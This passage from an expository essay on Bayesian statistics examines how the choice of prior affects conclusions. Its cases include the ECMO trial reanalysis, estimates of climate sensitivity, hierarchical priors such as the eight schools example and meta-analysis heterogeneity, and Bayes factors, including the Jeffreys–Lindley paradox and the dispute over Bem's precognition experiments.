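However, none of the priors was centred on harm. Moving the strongly sceptical prior's centre from 1.0 to 1.1 lowers the probability of benefit from 88% to about 75%. A doctor worried about bleeding or other complications might have found such a prior reasonable.

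A later health technology assessment, *Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, objected that the reanalysis was unplanned and that its flexible priors could explain the apparent benefit. The first objection is fair, because Goligher and colleagues chose the priors after the results were public, and they acknowledge that it was then too late to elicit opinions that the results had not influenced. The second is weak, because the probability of benefit remained high even under the sceptical priors, which pulled the estimate towards no effect.

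The trial's design is harder to account for. According to *Extracorporeal Gas Exchange for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, the trial stopped at 75% of its planned recruitment, and 28% of control patients later received ECMO as a rescue treatment. The trial therefore compared early ECMO with a strategy that often included late ECMO. Changing the prior can't show how using ECMO would compare with never using it.

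A meta-analysis, *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe acute respiratory distress syndrome in adult patients*, later estimated a relative risk of 0.76 (interval 0.61 to 0.95). This agrees with the reanalysis, but it isn't independent confirmation if the meta-analysis included EOLIA's patients.

The prior hardly affects the conclusion that early ECMO probably saves some lives, but it strongly affects the estimated probability that early ECMO lowers mortality by at least 10 percentage points. The size of the reduction could matter to a hospital deciding whether to pay for the machines and staff.

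### Climate sensitivity and the upper tail

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in global temperature from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1979, a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. By the mid-2000s, several statistical analyses had found more than a 5% chance that it exceeded 6 °C, a level that would make climate change far more dangerous.

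In *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, Annan and Hargreaves blamed much of this on uniform priors. Dave Frame and colleagues had proposed in 2005 that analysts use a prior that is uniform in whatever quantity they are estimating, and used a range from 0 to 20 °C. That prior gives a 70% probability to values above 6 °C before the analyst sees any data. Gabriele Hegerl and colleagues used a range from 0 to 10 °C, which still gives those values 40%.

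The data can't easily correct such a prior, because the relationship between sensitivity and what scientists measure is not linear. Satellites help measure the climate feedback L, the extra energy the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming. Sensitivity is about 3.7/L. As sensitivity rises from 10 to 20 °C, L falls only from 0.37 to 0.185, a change too small for satellites to detect reliably. The likelihood therefore levels off above zero as sensitivity rises, and a uniform prior with no upper limit gives an improper posterior. With an upper limit, the answer depends on where the analyst puts it.

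The table uses a feedback estimate of 2.3 watts per square metre per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.7. These figures closely reproduce the published result for the expert-style prior, which Annan and Hargreaves centred on 2.5 °C and deliberately gave a heavy upper tail.

| Prior | Prior probability above 6 °C | Posterior 95% upper limit | Posterior probability above 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
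| Uniform from 0 to 10 °C | 40% | 6.9 °C | 7% |
| Uniform from 0 to 20 °C | 70% | 12 °C | 14% |
| Uniform from 0 to 50 °C | 88% | 34 °C | 23% |
| Expert-style, heavy upper tail | 15% | 4.2 °C | 1% |
| Flat in the feedback L | Improper | 3.2 °C | 1% |

The last prior is the objective one for this measurement. Annan and Hargreaves obtained a 5% to 95% range of 1.2 to 3.6 °C with a prior based on a survey of climate experts.

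The experts in the survey already knew about recent warming, so combining their opinions with temperature records might count the same evidence twice. Annan and Hargreaves avoided this by using a satellite analysis published more than ten years after the survey. They also showed that their heavy-tailed prior still allowed a high estimate. If the satellite analysis had instead given a feedback of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior range would have been 6.4 to 14.3 °C.

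They also objected that Frame's rule can lead to a Dutch book. Suppose X is measured as 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A uniform prior on X gives a 2.3% chance that X is above 3, but a uniform prior on X⁴ gives a 7.8% chance that X⁴ is above 81, which is the same event. Someone who accepted both answers would pay 97 cents for a $1 ticket on X being below 3 and 7 cents for a $1 ticket on X⁴ being above 81. She would spend $1.04 and get back $1 whatever the value of X.

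Annan and Hargreaves were right about the uniform priors, whose arbitrary cut-offs are an example of what Berger called pseudo-Bayes. They were also right that analysts should combine different kinds of evidence, because the prior has too much influence when the only data set is weak. But they now seem somewhat overconfident that the upper limit was close to 4 °C.

In 2020, Annan, Hargreaves and Hegerl joined Sherwood, Webb and colleagues in a much larger assessment. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* combined studies of physical processes, temperature records since the nineteenth century and evidence from ancient climates. Its main prior was flat in the feedback rather than in sensitivity. The resulting 5% to 95% range for sensitivity was 2.3 to 4.7 °C. When the team tried other priors and allowed for other uncertainties, the limits stayed between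 2.0 and 5.7 °C. Their summary on Skeptical Science gives a 6% to 18% chance that sensitivity is more than 4.5 °C.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew heavily on this work in its 2021 assessment, which gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. The upper tail still depends somewhat on the analyst's choices, but the upper limits of 12 °C or more no longer appear.

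### Does the model matter more than the prior?

Berger's claim that the choice of model usually matters more than the prior is hard to test, because few studies vary both. The independent researcher Nic Lewis came close to such a test when he reanalyzed the 2020 climate assessment. He replaced its prior with an objective one, corrected what he considered errors in its likelihoods, and then revised many of its inputs, such as the strength of cloud feedback. He obtained a median of 2.16 °C and a 5% to 95% range of 1.55 to 3.2 °C, well below the original results.

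The revised inputs, not the objective prior, caused the drop. With the original inputs and corrected likelihoods, switching to the objective prior raised the median by less than 0.1 °C and the 95% limit by about 0.2 °C. Revising the inputs then lowered the median by about 1.1 °C and the limit by more than 1.8 °C. Rice (2025), in *Climate Sensitivity*, also attributes the difference between the two studies mostly to the choice of parameter values.

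Rice doubts Lewis's result because he doesn't find a sensitivity between 1.5 and 2 °C particularly plausible. He points out that the world has already warmed by about 1.5 °C and is still absorbing more energy than it loses, even though human influence on the climate hasn't yet reached the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide. His argument shows that using an objective prior doesn't make the other inputs objective.

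The comparison supports Berger only loosely, because Lewis mainly changed the numbers in the model and kept most of its equations. The support also depends on how much evidence the analyst has. When Lewis used only the historical records or only the evidence from ancient climates, the choice between the same two priors changed the 95% limit by about 1 °C. With the satellite data alone, the priors in the table gave limits from 3.2 to 34 °C, a much larger difference than Lewis's revisions made to the combined estimate. Berger's claim is therefore plausible when the data are informative, but with one weak source of evidence the prior can matter more than anything else in the analysis.

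## Estimating variation between groups when groups are few

A large data set can still contain very little evidence about one of the quantities being estimated. An experiment on thousands of pupils in eight schools provides only eight observations of how schools differ. The prior for the variation between schools can therefore affect the results no matter how many pupils take part.

### The eight schools

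Statisticians usually illustrate the problem using experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test scored from 200 to 800. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) describes how eight schools each estimated the effect of a short coaching programme on pupils' verbal scores. Donald Rubin analysed the results in 1981.

| School | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
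|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect (points) | 28 | 8 | −3 | 7 | −1 | 1 | 18 | 12 |
| Standard error | 15 | 10 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 18 |
| Estimate from a hierarchical model | 11 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 8 |

An analyst could take each estimate at face value, which gives 28 points for school A. She could also assume that coaching works equally well everywhere and use the precision-weighted average of 7.7 points for every school. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that the schools' true effects come from a common normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and it estimates both from the data. If μ and τ were known, the estimate for a school with observed effect y and standard error s would be

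μ + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (y − μ)

The common distribution acts as a prior for each school, and τ determines how strong that prior is. If τ is 5, school A's estimate keeps only 10% of its original distance from the average, and if τ is 15, it keeps half. The analyst can estimate τ from the data instead of choosing it, but τ then needs its own prior.

Testing more pupils in each school would help only up to a point. Suppose we tested so many that we knew each school's true effect exactly, and the standard deviation of those effects was 10 points. The classical 95% interval for τ would still run from 6.6 to 20 points with eight schools, and from 5.2 to 63 with three. With 100 schools, it would run from 8.8 to 11.6.

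### The inverse-gamma prior

For years, a standard prior for τ² was the inverse-gamma distribution with both parameters set to a tiny number ε, such as the 0.001 in the examples for BUGS. Its density is proportional to

(τ²)^(−ε−1) × exp(−ε/τ²)

This was convenient because the prior is conjugate when the other unknowns are held fixed. The prior also looks vague, but when ε is tiny, it is nearly flat on the logarithm of τ, down to values of τ around √ε. A value of τ between 0.1 and 1 point is then about as probable as one between 1 and 10 points.

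The data can't correct this, because schools with identical true effects would still get different estimates by chance. For the eight schools, τ = 0 fits best, and the likelihood is still 80% of its maximum at τ = 5 and 40% at τ = 10. As ε shrinks, the prior extends further towards zero, where the likelihood stays high, so more of the posterior is near zero. In the limit, the posterior is improper.

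In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) compared three supposedly noninformative priors on these data: a flat prior on τ and inverse-gamma priors with ε = 1 and ε = 0.001. The flat prior let the posterior follow the data, but the inverse-gamma priors largely determined the posterior. The table gives the posterior under these three priors and three others.

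| Prior | Median of τ | Probability that τ is below 1 point | Estimate for school A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on τ | 5.2 | 10% | 11.4 |
| Flat on τ² | 9.8 | 1% | 14.6 |
| Half-Cauchy on τ, scale 25 | 4.8 | 11% | 10.9 |
| Inverse-gamma on τ², ε = 1 | 1.2 | 38% | 8.0 |
| Inverse-gamma on τ², ε = 0.001 | 0.6 | 60% | 8.5 |
| Inverse-gamma on τ², ε = 0.000001 | 0.1 | 76% | 8.2 |

With any of the inverse-gamma priors, the analyst would conclude that coaching works about equally well everywhere, but that conclusion would come mostly from the prior. The two flat priors also disagree, because a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another, as Fisher objected. Gelman prefers the standard deviation to the variance partly because it has the same units as the effects, so people can judge whether a value is plausible.

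### Three schools and the half-Cauchy prior

A flat prior on τ works well with eight schools but not with very few groups. With one or two groups, the posterior is improper. With three, it is proper but has an extremely long upper tail, as Gelman showed by repeating the analysis with only schools A, B and C.

His remedy was a half-Cauchy prior, whose density is proportional to

1/(1 + (τ/A)²)

The half-Cauchy prior is nearly flat for values well below its scale A and then falls off gradually. He set A to 25 points, a little higher than he expected τ to be, and considered 100 a realistic upper limit for τ. With a flat prior, 14% of the three-school posterior lies above that limit, compared with 0.5% with the half-Cauchy prior.

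Gelman judged that the half-Cauchy prior removed the unrealistic tail without distorting the rest of the distribution. That is a little generous, since the prior also lowers the median of τ from 23 points to 11. With three schools, an analyst who uses this prior relies heavily on her judgement about the scale. But that judgement concerns test scores, so a teacher could dispute it, whereas few people could say whether ε should be 0.001 or 0.01.

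He recommended starting with a flat prior on τ and switching to the half-Cauchy or a related distribution when there are fewer than about five groups. He also showed that these distributions keep the computational convenience of the inverse-gamma if the analyst writes the model slightly differently, which removed the main reason for using the inverse-gamma.

### Meta-analyses of a few trials

A random-effects meta-analysis uses the same model with trials in place of schools. τ measures how much a treatment's true effect varies between trials, and a larger τ usually gives a wider interval for the average effect.

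Most meta-analyses are closer in size to the three-school example than to the eight-school one. *Characteristics of meta-analyses and their component studies in the Cochrane Database* (Davey, Turner and colleagues, 2011) examined 22,453 meta-analyses and found a median of three studies each. The lower quartile was two, so a flat prior on τ would give no usable posterior in at least a quarter of them.

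Lambert and colleagues (2005), in *How vague is vague?*, tested how much the choice among vague priors matters. They simulated meta-analyses of 5, 10 and 30 studies, with three levels of variation between studies for each size. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of the nine combinations and analysed every one with 13 priors that researchers might call vague.

The choice of prior strongly affected estimates of the variation between studies when there were five studies, but mattered much less when there were 30. Estimates of the average treatment effect were unbiased under all the priors, but the width and coverage of their intervals varied. Two analysts who both believed their priors had little influence on the results could therefore have disagreed about whether a treatment worked.

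In *Trying to be precise about vagueness*, Senn criticised the study's practical example and argued that the priors for the average effect and the variation were unreasonable when taken together. For instance, a drug that does nothing in any trial has no variation in its effect, but separate vague priors can't express this connection. His criticism is a reason to choose better priors, but it doesn't weaken the finding that common priors give different results.

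Frequentist methods also have this difficulty. *Bayesian Approaches for Confirmatory Trials in Rare Diseases* reports a comparison by Tim Friede and colleagues for meta-analyses of two studies. The standard frequentist interval had poor coverage, while two corrected versions were often too wide to be useful. Bayesian intervals with priors covering plausible amounts of variation generally fell between these extremes.

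Analysts can also use a formal rule to choose the prior. *Meta-analysis with Jeffreys priors* (2025) compares a Jeffreys prior that treats the variation between studies as a nuisance parameter with one that treats both the average effect and the variation as quantities of interest. In simulations of small meta-analyses, the second prior did better than standard frequentist methods for yes-or-no outcomes, but not for continuous ones.

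### Reanalysing published network meta-analyses

By reanalysing real data, *Prior Choices of Between-Study Heterogeneity in Contemporary Bayesian Network Meta-analyses* (Rosenberger, Xing and colleagues, 2021) comes closer than simulations can to showing how often the prior changes published results. A network meta-analysis compares many treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. For example, if some trials have tested drug A against a placebo and others have tested drug B against a placebo, it can compare A with B indirectly.

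The team searched three leading medical journals from 2010 to 2018 and found 44 Bayesian network meta-analyses. In 52% of these, the authors didn't state their prior for the variation between studies, and in 84% they gave no reason for it. The team compared nine noninformative priors with an informative one estimated from earlier meta-analyses, using 18 networks with yes-or-no outcomes and complete public data, including some originally analyzed with frequentist methods.

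The estimated treatment effects hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99 across all the networks. The intervals changed more, as did the number of treatment comparisons, out of 942, whose 95% interval excluded the value for no difference.

| Prior for the variation between studies | Comparisons that excluded no difference |
|---|---|
| Informative, from earlier meta-analyses | 236 |
| Inverse-gamma, ε = 0.1 | 194 |
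| Inverse-gamma, ε = 0.01 | 218 |
| Inverse-gamma, ε = 0.001 | 232 |
| Flat on τ, upper limit 2, 5 or 10 | 211 to 212 |
| Half-normal on τ, variance 0.5, 1 or 2 | 213 to 216 |

Changing ε in the inverse-gamma prior from 0.1 to 0.001 added 38 positive findings, while changing the limit of the flat prior added at most one. The inverse-gamma prior with ε = 0.001 agreed best with the informative prior, but that agreement is a poor reason to use it. Both priors favour small variation between groups, but the inverse-gamma prior does so whether or not earlier trials support it. The inverse-gamma prior also produced five positive findings that the informative prior did not.

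Despite the overall agreement, the networks differed widely. In the largest, which compared antidepressants using 473 studies, all the priors led to the same conclusion on all 231 comparisons. In the smallest, which had nine studies and 792 men with chronic prostatitis, the informative prior gave two positive findings and the others gave none. A network of 21 beta blocker trials also showed only moderate agreement under most priors, so even 21 studies may be too few when they cover eight treatments.

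These results are the best direct evidence here on how often the prior changes a conclusion. Rosenberger and colleagues note that leading journals may publish larger networks than other journals, so if anything, the results probably understate the frequency.

### Priors from past meta-analyses

The informative priors in that comparison come from the Cochrane database, which also supplied the priors for treatment effects described earlier. Researchers build them by adding another level to the hierarchical model. Each past meta-analysis has its own τ, drawn from a common distribution, and the fitted distribution predicts τ for the next meta-analysis. In *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple methods for their application* (2014), Turner, Jackson and colleagues used 14,886 meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes.

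The priors that Rosenberger's team used depend on what the trials measured. In comparisons of two drugs, the prior median of τ on the log-odds scale is about 0.12 for deaths from any cause, but 0.31 for subjective outcomes such as pain. If the average odds ratio is 0.8, the true odds ratio lies between 0.63 and 1.01 in 95% of trials when τ is 0.12, and between 0.44 and 1.47 when τ is 0.31. Using one default prior for both outcomes ignores this difference.

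As with treatment effects, the choice of past studies also matters. Panaro, Röver and Friede (2026), in *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis*, compare four priors for τ on the log-odds scale:

| Source of the prior | Median of τ | 95th percentile | Probability that τ is 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| General judgement, half-normal with scale 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 5% |
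| Cochrane meta-analyses, 2014 study | 0.28 | 1.16 | 7% |
| Cochrane meta-analyses with subgroups, 2026 study | 0.27 | 0.78 | 1% |
| IQWiG, the German health technology agency | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0% |

IQWiG's prior implies about half as much variation between trials as the Cochrane priors do, because the agency combines trials that are more alike. It would suit a regulator with equally strict rules about which trials to combine, but it could make the results of a broad review look more certain than they should.

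Panaro and colleagues also estimated priors for how much the difference in a treatment's effect between two kinds of patient varies from trial to trial. This variation is even harder to estimate, because the difference between two equal-sized subgroups has twice the standard error of the overall effect. But across 3,062 past meta-analyses this variation was usually small, perhaps because features of a trial that raise or lower the effect in both subgroups cancel out.

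They applied their prior to trials of intravenous iron for heart failure. The table compares the effect on hospital stays and cardiovascular deaths in women and men. A ratio above 1 means that iron helped women less.

| Half-normal prior for τ | All six trials | Four largest trials |
|---|---|---|
| Scale 1.0 | 1.40 (1.03 to 1.91) | 1.32 (0.89 to 1.94) |
| Scale 0.5 | 1.40 (1.05 to 1.86) | 1.33 (0.95 to 1.84) |
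| Scale 0.1 | 1.39 (1.13 to 1.72) | 1.34 (1.07 to 1.67) |
| Scale 0.07, from past meta-analyses | 1.39 (1.14 to 1.70) | 1.34 (1.09 to 1.66) |

The analysis supports a difference between the sexes under every prior when it includes six trials, but only under the narrow priors when it includes four. The trials barely change the narrowest prior for τ, which has a median of 0.05 in both the prior and the posterior.

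That prior also rests on less evidence than the total of 3,062 suggests. Only 28 of the meta-analyses used this measure of effect, and half of those contained just two studies. The half-normal curve also simplifies the distribution the team estimated, lowering its 99th percentile from 0.38 to 0.18. A prior estimated from data is easier to defend than one chosen by habit, but here a cautious analyst would report the wider intervals too.

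### Structural equation models

Psychologists face a similar problem with structural equation models. These models link several regressions and often include quantities that nobody measures directly, such as depression inferred from questionnaire answers. With few participants, the data provide little information about some of the variances, so the default priors can strongly influence the results.

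In 2018, Sara van Erp, Joris Mulder and Daniel Oberski simulated such models with default priors that were improper, vague but proper, or partly estimated from the data. The defaults sometimes performed very differently, especially in small samples. In 2020, Sanne Smid and colleagues reviewed the simulation studies in this field and concluded that Bayesian estimates with diffuse default priors can be severely biased when samples are small, often more so than frequentist estimates, and that only adding prior information reduces the bias.

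This is a problem for the psychologists in van de Schoot's review who gave small samples as their reason for using Bayesian methods. The default prior in Mplus is flat on the variance, which in the eight schools example nearly doubled the median of τ compared with a flat prior on the standard deviation. But informative priors may look better in the simulations than they would in practice, because researchers who simulate data know the true values and often centre the priors on them, while a psychologist analysing real data could centre hers in the wrong place.

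### What statisticians now recommend

Statisticians now widely advise against inverse-gamma priors with tiny parameters. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argued that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default where a proper prior is necessary. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, likewise say that inverse-gamma priors are generally discouraged. They accept a flat prior on τ when there are many studies, but want a proper, weakly informative one when there are few.

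The objection applies more to the tiny parameters than to the inverse-gamma family. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025) reports that JASP's default for standardised differences is an inverse-gamma prior with parameters 1 and 0.15, placed on τ itself. Half of its probability lies below 0.22 and only 5% below 0.05, so it isn't concentrated near zero. JASP also offers priors based on Cochrane meta-analyses.

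Many analysts have since moved from the half-Cauchy to the half-normal, which has a much lighter tail. Gelman wrote in *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018) that he and his colleagues now favoured a half-normal with scale 1. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) also uses half-normal priors, because with at least 100 sites the data determine τ well and the lighter tail makes the computation more stable. Computational convenience is a good reason to choose a prior when there are this many groups.

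Statisticians haven't agreed on the scale. Röver's group suggest that overestimating τ is often the less harmful error, because it gives wider intervals and less borrowing between studies. That is sensible for a regulator who fears false claims, but a wide interval can also hide a real benefit or harm. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that a single trial usually has too few subgroups to estimate τ, so it suggests slightly more informative priors than the usual half-normal with scale 0.5 or 1, such as one whose scale equals the effect the trial was designed to detect.

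Repeating the analysis with several scales shows whether the disagreement matters. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* reduces the scale of a half-normal prior from 100 to 0.1. This narrows the interval for the average effect by 18.4% in a meta-analysis of nine cancer trials, but by only 5.4% in a meta-analysis of 54 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone.

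The dependence is greatest when an analyst borrows from a single earlier study, since one study contains no information about variation between studies. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* examines a case where the log hazard ratio has a standard error of 0.451. For predicting the effect in a new trial, the earlier study's effective sample size would be 62% of its actual number of patients if τ were 0.25, 29% if τ were 0.5, and 9% if τ were 1. The article uses a half-normal prior with scale 0.5, which it describes as reasonably conservative, and then examines other scales and distributions because the conclusions depend heavily on this choice.

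## Testing hypotheses: why the prior matters even with much data

Enough data will usually outweigh any reasonable prior when an analyst estimates an effect, but not when she uses a Bayes factor to test whether the effect exists. The test requires a prior for how large the effect would be if it existed, and the width of that prior continues to affect the Bayes factor however much data she collects.

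### A Bayes factor for a normal mean

Suppose a treatment changes a measurement by an unknown average amount μ, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 1. An analyst compares the hypothesis that μ is exactly zero with the hypothesis that it is not, under which she gives μ a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ.

If there is no effect, the average x̄ of n patients has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/n. If there is an effect, μ varies as well, so the variance of x̄ is τ² + 1/n. The Bayes factor for no effect is the first density divided by the second, both taken at the observed average. Writing z for x̄√n, the number of standard errors between the average and zero, this gives

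BF = √(1 + nτ²) × exp(−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²))

The exponential term shrinks as z grows, because an average far from zero is unlikely if there is no effect. The square root grows with τ, because a wide prior spreads its predictions over many possible averages, giving each little probability.

Suppose the average change in 100 patients is 0.25. Then z is 2.5, and the two-sided P value is 0.012. The third column of the table assumes the analyst gave the two hypotheses equal probability before the trial.

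| Prior standard deviation τ | Bayes factor | Probability of no effect | Estimate if there is an effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.4 to 1 for an effect | 16% | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.38) |
| 1 | 2.2 to 1 for an effect | 31% | 0.25 (0.05 to 0.44) |
| 10 | 4.4 to 1 for no effect | 81% | 0.25 (0.05 to 0.45) |

The two wider priors give almost the same estimate but lead to opposite conclusions. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, derives an equation for the prior width at which the conclusion reverses, which is 2.26 in this example. He proves that such a width exists for every result with |z| > 1, which includes every result significant at the 5% level.

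Support for an effect is greatest when the prior is concentrated exactly on the observed average. Etz calculates in *New revision of How to become a Bayesian in eight easy steps* that this maximum is 6.83 to 1 for a result with a P value of 0.05. For z = 2.5, it is about 23 to 1. But support for no effect has no maximum, because the analyst can always increase it by widening the prior.

### Why more data don't help

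Suppose the average stays at 0.25 as the trial grows. With 10,000 patients, z is 25, and the Bayes factor overwhelmingly favors an effect under all three priors. Yet the Bayes factor for an effect is about 9.7 times as large with τ = 1 as with τ = 10, just as it was with 100 patients. Once the data are precise, the probability of the data under the effect hypothesis is proportional to the prior density at the observed average, and that density doesn't depend on the number of patients. When the analyst only estimates μ, the height of the density cancels out.

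If the effect is real, the evidence eventually becomes so strong that a factor of 9.7 does not change the conclusion. The factor matters in borderline cases, which can occur at any sample size. The next table keeps z at 2.5 and τ at 1.

| Patients | Observed average | P value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 2.2 to 1 for an effect |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 4.4 to 1 for no effect |
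| 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.012 | 44 to 1 for no effect |

In all three trials, a significance test rejects the hypothesis of no effect, while the Bayes factor increasingly supports that hypothesis. This conflict is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, which Dennis Lindley published as "A statistical paradox" in 1957. It arises because someone with τ = 1 expects effects of around one standard deviation. An average of 0.0025 is a little surprising if there is no effect, but far more surprising if the effect could have been anywhere between −2 and 2. Someone who expected effects of around 0.002 would use τ = 0.002, and the Bayes factor from the same million patients would then favor an effect by 5.4 to 1.

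Lovric gives the example of a trial with 5,000 patients and a P value of 0.05. The Bayes factor for no effect is 0.62 with τ = 0.05, 7.3 with τ = 0.707 and 20.7 with τ = 2. He calls the priors across this 33-fold range "scientifically defensible", which is too generous, because a prior with τ = 2 gives a 62% probability that the effect exceeds one standard deviation, and few trialists would believe that. Even without that prior, the range is almost twelvefold, and the Bayes factor still favors an effect with τ = 0.05 and no effect with τ = 0.707.

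### Why vague and improper priors fail

A prior with a standard deviation of 1,000 would be harmless for estimating the effect in the 100-patient trial, but it badly distorts the test, giving a Bayes factor of 439 to 1 in favor of no effect. As τ increases further, the support for no effect grows without limit, whatever the data are. An analyst who picks a very wide prior to be neutral has therefore almost decided the question in advance. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) states that "priors are never uninformative when it comes to Bayes factors".

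Improper priors fail more completely. A flat prior over the whole real line can have a density of 1 everywhere or 1,000 everywhere. Both give the same posterior, since the constant cancels in Bayes' theorem. But the Bayes factor in favor of an effect is 1,000 times as large with the second density, and nothing determines which density is right.

*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conversations with AI about conspiracy theories, shows how the prior's width affects Bayes factors in real data. It compares several experimental conditions with a baseline, using normal priors with standard deviations of 10, 20 and 40. For one condition, the Bayes factor for no difference was 4.56, 9.11 and 17.70, roughly doubling each time the standard deviation doubled. In the only condition with evidence of a difference, the Bayes factor for that difference fell from 38.5 to 9.3 as the prior widened. No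 Bayes factor switched from favoring one hypothesis to favoring the other, but several crossed 10, the usual threshold for strong evidence.

### Default Bayes factors

Jeffreys's solution was a standard prior of moderate width. He measured the effect in standard deviations, δ = μ/σ, so the units wouldn't matter. He then gave δ a Cauchy distribution centered on zero with scale 1, which puts half the probability between −1 and 1.

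Jeffreys had a technical reason for preferring a Cauchy prior to a normal one. Suppose five measurements are all far from zero and almost identical. As the spread between them shrinks, the evidence for an effect should grow without limit. But with a standard normal prior on the standardized effect size δ, the Bayes factor for these five measurements can never exceed 36. The Cauchy's heavy tails remove this limit.

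Arnold Zellner and Aloysius Siow extended the idea to regression in 1980. In 2009, Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues introduced it to psychologists as a default t-test, often called the JZS test after Jeffreys, Zellner and Siow. The unknown σ still gets an improper prior, which is acceptable because σ appears in both hypotheses and the arbitrary constant cancels. The R package BayesFactor and the program JASP now use a narrower default scale of 0.707. If σ is known, this default prior gives about 2.3 to 1 for an effect in the 100-patient example, and Jeffreys's original scale gives about 1.7 to 1.

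Berger settles for a convention here. He says that choosing between models is harder for objective Bayesians because they can usually put diffuse priors only on quantities that the models share, which by definition excludes the quantity being tested. He calls model selection "a can of worms for both objectivists and subjectivists", but argues that it needs objective methods more than estimation does. With 60 possible predictors, there are more than a quintillion possible regressions, and nobody can elicit a prior for each. An analyst may also discard a model the day after building it, which makes careful elicitation a poor use of time.

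A convention makes results comparable between studies without making them right. As Lovric recounts, Robert objected in 2016 that the argument for heavy tails leaves the scale undetermined, so the choice is largely arbitrary. In Lovric's example of 50 observations with z = 2, the default scale gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1, so a slightly narrower prior favors an effect and a slightly wider one favors no effect. This reversal matters little, because the Bayes factors on either side are about 0.9 and 1.3, which are too close to 1 to support a conclusion.

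### The dispute over precognition

The choice of scale became a public argument in 2011, when the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense future events. The experiments had more than 1,000 participants, and Bem reported significant results in eight of them. In the first, 100 people guessed which side of a screen a picture would appear on. For erotic pictures, they were right 53.1% of the time, with a P value of 0.01.

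In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) reanalyzed ten of Bem's tests using the default prior with scale 1. Only one test gave a Bayes factor above 3 for precognition, while three gave a Bayes factor above 3 against it and six were inconclusive. They also objected that Bem had partly explored his data before choosing what to test. His first experiment, for instance, also included neutral, negative and romantic pictures, but only the erotic ones gave a positive result.

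In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, Bem and the statisticians Utts and Johnson replied that the default prior gives a 57% probability to effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations and 6% to effects above 10. If precognition were that strong, its existence would not be in dispute. They instead used a normal prior centered on zero, with 90% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, based on typical effects in psychology and on earlier research into psychic phenomena. The table shows the Bayes factors for precognition under both priors.

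| Experiment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prior | 1.64 | 1.05 | 1.82 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 5.88 | 0.63 |
| Informed prior | 4.94 | 3.45 | 5.35 | 1.76 | 2.74 | 3.78 | 0.50 | 1.62 | 10.12 | 13,669 |

The informed prior raises the typical experiment's Bayes factor only about threefold, but multiplying nine such changes makes a more than 21,000-fold difference. Multiplying the Bayes factors is correct only if each experiment has its own effect, drawn independently from the prior, as Bem and his co-authors assumed. The penalty for a wide prior then applies nine times. If all nine experiments measured one common effect, the penalty would apply once, and the two combined Bayes factors would differ by a factor of three or four. So the gap in the last column comes as much from the method of combining the results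 as from the priors.

Bem's side was right that the default prior was too wide for this question. Replication Index's *Wagenmakers’ Default Prior is Inconsistent with the Observed Results in Psychologial Research* (2016) added that advocates of the default had apparently never checked it against the effects psychologists actually observe. But the informed prior has weaknesses too. Earlier psychic research may share the flaws of Bem's experiments. The large survey that Bem and colleagues cite also found a typical correlation of 0.21, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations between two groups of equal size and would support a somewhat wider prior than theirs.

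Wagenmakers and colleagues claimed that their conclusion held for a wide range of priors. Bem and colleagues replied that this range contained only diffuse Cauchy priors, and that a Cauchy prior with 90% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5 gives a combined Bayes factor of 1,964. Wagenmakers's group wrote a rebuttal that defended their arguments. They never submitted it to a journal, but Wagenmakers later posted it online, as he recounts in Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*.

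The prior probability that precognition exists is separate from how large the effect would be. For illustration, Wagenmakers and colleagues put this probability at 10⁻²⁰, partly because casinos still make money. With a prior that low, a Bayes factor of 13,669 makes no practical difference. Rouder and Richard Morey combined the experiments by another method and obtained a Bayes factor of 40 to 1 in favor of precognition, but remained unconvinced. They explained that someone who thought precognition as likely as not should now give odds of 40 to 1 for it, while a sceptic who began at a million to one against should move to 25,000 to one against (Medical Xpress, 2011).

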